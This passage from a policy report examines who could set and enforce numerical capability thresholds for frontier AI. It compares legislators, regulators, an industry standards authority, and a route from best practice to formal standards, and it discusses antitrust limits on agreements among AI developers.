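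Agreeing on numerical values would be harder. According to the Forum, developers have no standard quantitative definition of a severe harm, though their frameworks generally concern economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars or severe harm to many people. The British government's risk register calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. California's and New York's laws use much lower figures of $1 billion in damage and 50 casualties. Because these figures differ so much, a committee could not simply copy one, even for severity, which is the easier half of a risk threshold.

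A committee would also have to choose a baseline. A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual rise in total risk that a moving one allows, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it could leave a cautious company behind competitors with weaker safeguards. The Forum calls the choice an open question that might benefit from a common industry-wide approach. The baseline is a more promising subject for consensus than the limit, because a committee could agree on a fixed reference year without first agreeing on how much added risk is acceptable.

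On the limit itself, the Forum wrote that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". An INCITS committee is open to diverse stakeholders, but a few dozen volunteers with time to spare are a narrow sample of the public. The Forum's members may therefore have a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, to leave the limit out.

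ANSI's rules require a public review before approval, so outsiders will be able to see whether the draft contains a numerical threshold and compare the draft with the published text.

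## Who would set the limit and make it binding

INCITS cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. A capability limit in its framework would be binding only if a law, a regulator, a contract or an agreement among developers made it so. The table compares four arrangements that were in use or under discussion in late 2026. It assumes that a committee has settled on a test, such as test T, and that someone still has to set the limit at 15, 20 or 30 tasks.

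| Who sets the limit | What they could decide | How fast they could change it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators, with an agency to update it | Which models the rules cover, which harms count and what must follow | Three to six months for an EU update; a new law in California | The European Parliament or Council; California's legislature or governor |
| A regulator | Minimum thresholds and safeguards | One review cycle; at once in an emergency | Courts, or Congress |
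| The companies | Tests and thresholds for those that join | Possibly weeks | Any developer that stays out or leaves |
| Government institutes and developers, then a standards body | Test methods first, perhaps levels later | Months for guidance, up to three years for a standard | Developers that withhold access; a quarter of the votes at ISO |

### Legislators draw the line and an agency updates it

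In the EU, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold already has legal consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

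The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a "delegated act", which amends details that legislators have left to it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either of them can extend to six. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. The same power lets the Commission add benchmarks, so it could in principle adopt test T alongside the compute figure. It can also single out a model below the threshold, which helps with models that gained dangerous abilities without much extra compute.

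However, the threshold determines only who must assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the EU Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify these criteria, but Martino Lena points out that they also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

Some of their choices look technical but can decide the result. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model that declines a task may well be able to do it. Suppose a model solves 15 of the 50 tasks in test T, refuses 8 and fails the rest. It scores 15 if refusals count as failures and 23 if they count as successes, so this choice alone decides whether it crosses a limit of 20. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of such decisions and require developers to record what they chose. Martino Lena does not propose fixed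 safety standards, considering them overly optimistic because the technology moves so fast.

California's SB 53 defines how severe a catastrophe must be but leaves the rest of the threshold to developers. It requires the risk of one to be "foreseeable and material" rather than specifying a probability. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois has a similar law.

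For now, the reference to standards still leaves the company to set its own limit. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform its framework for Californian and European law, and that standard requires a company to choose its own risk criteria. If INCITS published a limit of 20 tasks, existing law would require large developers in California to explain how they had taken it into account. A developer could probably consider the number, keep its own limit of 30 and still comply.

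California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $900 million. Fining developers for breaching their own frameworks also gives them a reason to make those frameworks lenient or vague.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, defends this starting point on the grounds that companies hold much of the expertise and a premature rule could entrench a policy that doesn't work. The law therefore makes companies disclose evidence that later policymakers can use, and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. Its revision process is slower than the EU's. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether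 to update the main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The governor could veto any change, as Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024.

### A regulator sets minimums that can only tighten

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give a federal regulator more of the decision. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

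Each developer would write its own thresholds, based on model behaviour or test results, for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The regulator would judge these thresholds against federal minimum standards. For example, if the standard required developers to act once a model could complete eight-hour hacking challenges, a threshold set at 40-hour challenges would fail. Private auditors might one day check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would judge whether a framework is adequate.

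ARI wants a minimum that can rise from one review to the next but never fall, because developers can now revise their safety commitments at will. The public's margin of safety must not fall, but the regulator could relax a technical requirement if safeguards improved. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of misuse and a later version stops 99%. A model could then be ten times as harmful without safeguards and leave the public no worse off. But to set a new limit on a test score, the regulator would have to know which score corresponds to ten times the harm, and no one can yet calculate that.

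A rule against relaxing the limit also makes the choice of the first number more important. Wassenaar members could agree on limits for computers partly because they knew they could loosen them later. Developers would fight harder against a limit they expected to be permanent, and a careful regulator might start with a lenient one. ARI's main protection against a lasting mistake is that the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

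If the standards missed a danger, senior officials could halt development or release immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The ordinary standards would probably be challenged in court too, as OSHA's exposure limits were, and the regulator would need better evidence than OSHA had.

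ARI also argues in its blueprint that the American government already blocks models without a published limit, writing that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials can act quickly this way, but developers cannot prepare for a limit they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same limit each time.

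Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give government agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels with required safeguards for each. It models the scale on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The Department of Energy sorts many nuclear facilities by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure, while biosafety levels rest on expert judgement about how a germ spreads and how serious the disease is. Six months might be enough to write an AI scale based on expert judgement, but one based on measurements would first need tests that laboratories can reproduce.

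### The companies set the limit themselves

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the organisation would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. The Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator with industry input that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

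The government's version stalled. According to a Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a standards authority without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

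The authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, so it would almost certainly have to choose a capability threshold. 李 adds that the first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the rules might cover their models later if those models reach the threshold. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the US government's testing centre.

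On 29 September, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Companies can adopt or abandon a voluntary commitment at once. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes the document as a path towards self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

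The main arguments for letting companies decide are speed and expertise. A few developers could agree on a limit within weeks and change it when a new model made it obsolete. They already have the test results, cost figures and records of misuse that an ISO committee would have to ask for. Hassabis also argued that a testing body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale tests.

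The main objection is that a limit could serve the interests of those who write it. It could be too lenient on them, or it could be expensive for small companies to meet but cheap for large ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone.

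*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's example supports that distinction. FINRA sets numeric limits, such as the rule that an investor who borrows money to buy shares must generally keep a stake of at least 25% of their value. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve FINRA's rules. Most brokers that deal with the public must join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. An AI authority without government oversight would have no agency approving its rules, and developers could decline to join unless a law required them to.

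A smaller project comes closer to FINRA's legal position. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced on 1 December that the exchange wanted independent annual examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. With the SEC's approval, an exchange can enforce its rules on the companies it lists, but it has no power over a developer that lists elsewhere or stays private. The examinations would show whether a company follows its policies, but they would not set a limit on what its models can do.

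### Best practice first, a formal standard later

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a more gradual route in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge during development as well as after release. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers and others, and expects that these could later inform formal technical standards. It does not seek to make the practices mandatory.

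A standards committee would then start from methods that people had already tried, which could save much of the time needed for a first draft. The approach suits test methods best. Developers and government testers could learn by running test T how many attempts and what token budget give a stable score, and a committee could write down the result. They would learn less about how much risk is acceptable, because a release that causes no harm may have been safe or merely lucky.

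AISI also relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, because it has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena, although a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. A developer that dislikes an emerging limit could therefore slow the work by withholding its model, without voting against the limit.

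The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to close this gap. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten weaknesses in British AI safety policy, beginning with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. It also notes that the government has no statutory power to access models or halt their deployment. It concludes that the government, informed by research and accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. AISI would supply evidence but not choose the limit. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British limit could restrict what they offer in Britain more easily than what they build.

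In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on governments in September to develop common measures of AI's progress towards improving itself, and "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory rules based on capabilities, and wants to build voluntary standards with other developers in the meantime. Lehane did not say where the bars should be. Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining loss about ten weeks later.

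Governments can also enforce a voluntary standard by buying only from developers that meet it. RAND describes four models for enforcing AI security, one of which is a programme that authorises developers for federal use. The other three are government-enforced standards, an industry consortium that certifies firms, and self-regulation with closer government help. Federal authorisation works best on companies that want government contracts, since a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal sales.

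### When competitors agree on a limit

American antitrust law makes agreements among developers risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and if companies promise one another not to sell a model that solves more than 20 tasks, they are agreeing to withhold a better product from their customers.

A joint safety project can also conceal a harmful agreement between companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An agreement among AI developers could do similar damage if they all promised to wait for a safeguard that none of them was trying to build quickly.

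Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would have to avoid the same argument, for example by showing that a particular limit prevents a particular harm.

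On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements alone are weak evidence of one. A signed numerical limit would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

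Companies can pursue a common limit with less antitrust risk by jointly lobbying for a law, because antitrust law generally does not reach attempts to influence government. Close public supervision can also protect a self-regulator. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising the practice. The planned Standards Authority would have less antitrust protection than FINRA, and less accountability, because the government would supervise it less closely.

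The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition, instead of treating the work as automatically illegal. If the body notifies the government within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple damages. To qualify, the body needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. An accredited developer such as INCITS is well placed to meet these conditions. An authority run by three competitors would struggle to show a balance of interests unless it admitted customers, smaller developers and independent experts.

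The Act protects the standards body but not the companies that take part, which can be held liable for how they influence a vote. In 1980, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's annual meeting and vote against allowing plastic electrical conduit in buildings. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 391. The recruits had broken none of the association's rules, but a jury awarded a plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million, which was tripled by law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. A frontier developer that filled a committee with its supporters to get a limit its rivals could not meet would run the same risk.

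In November 2026, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. In such guidance, regulators could approve shared tests more easily than shared limits, because competitors can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing to withhold it.
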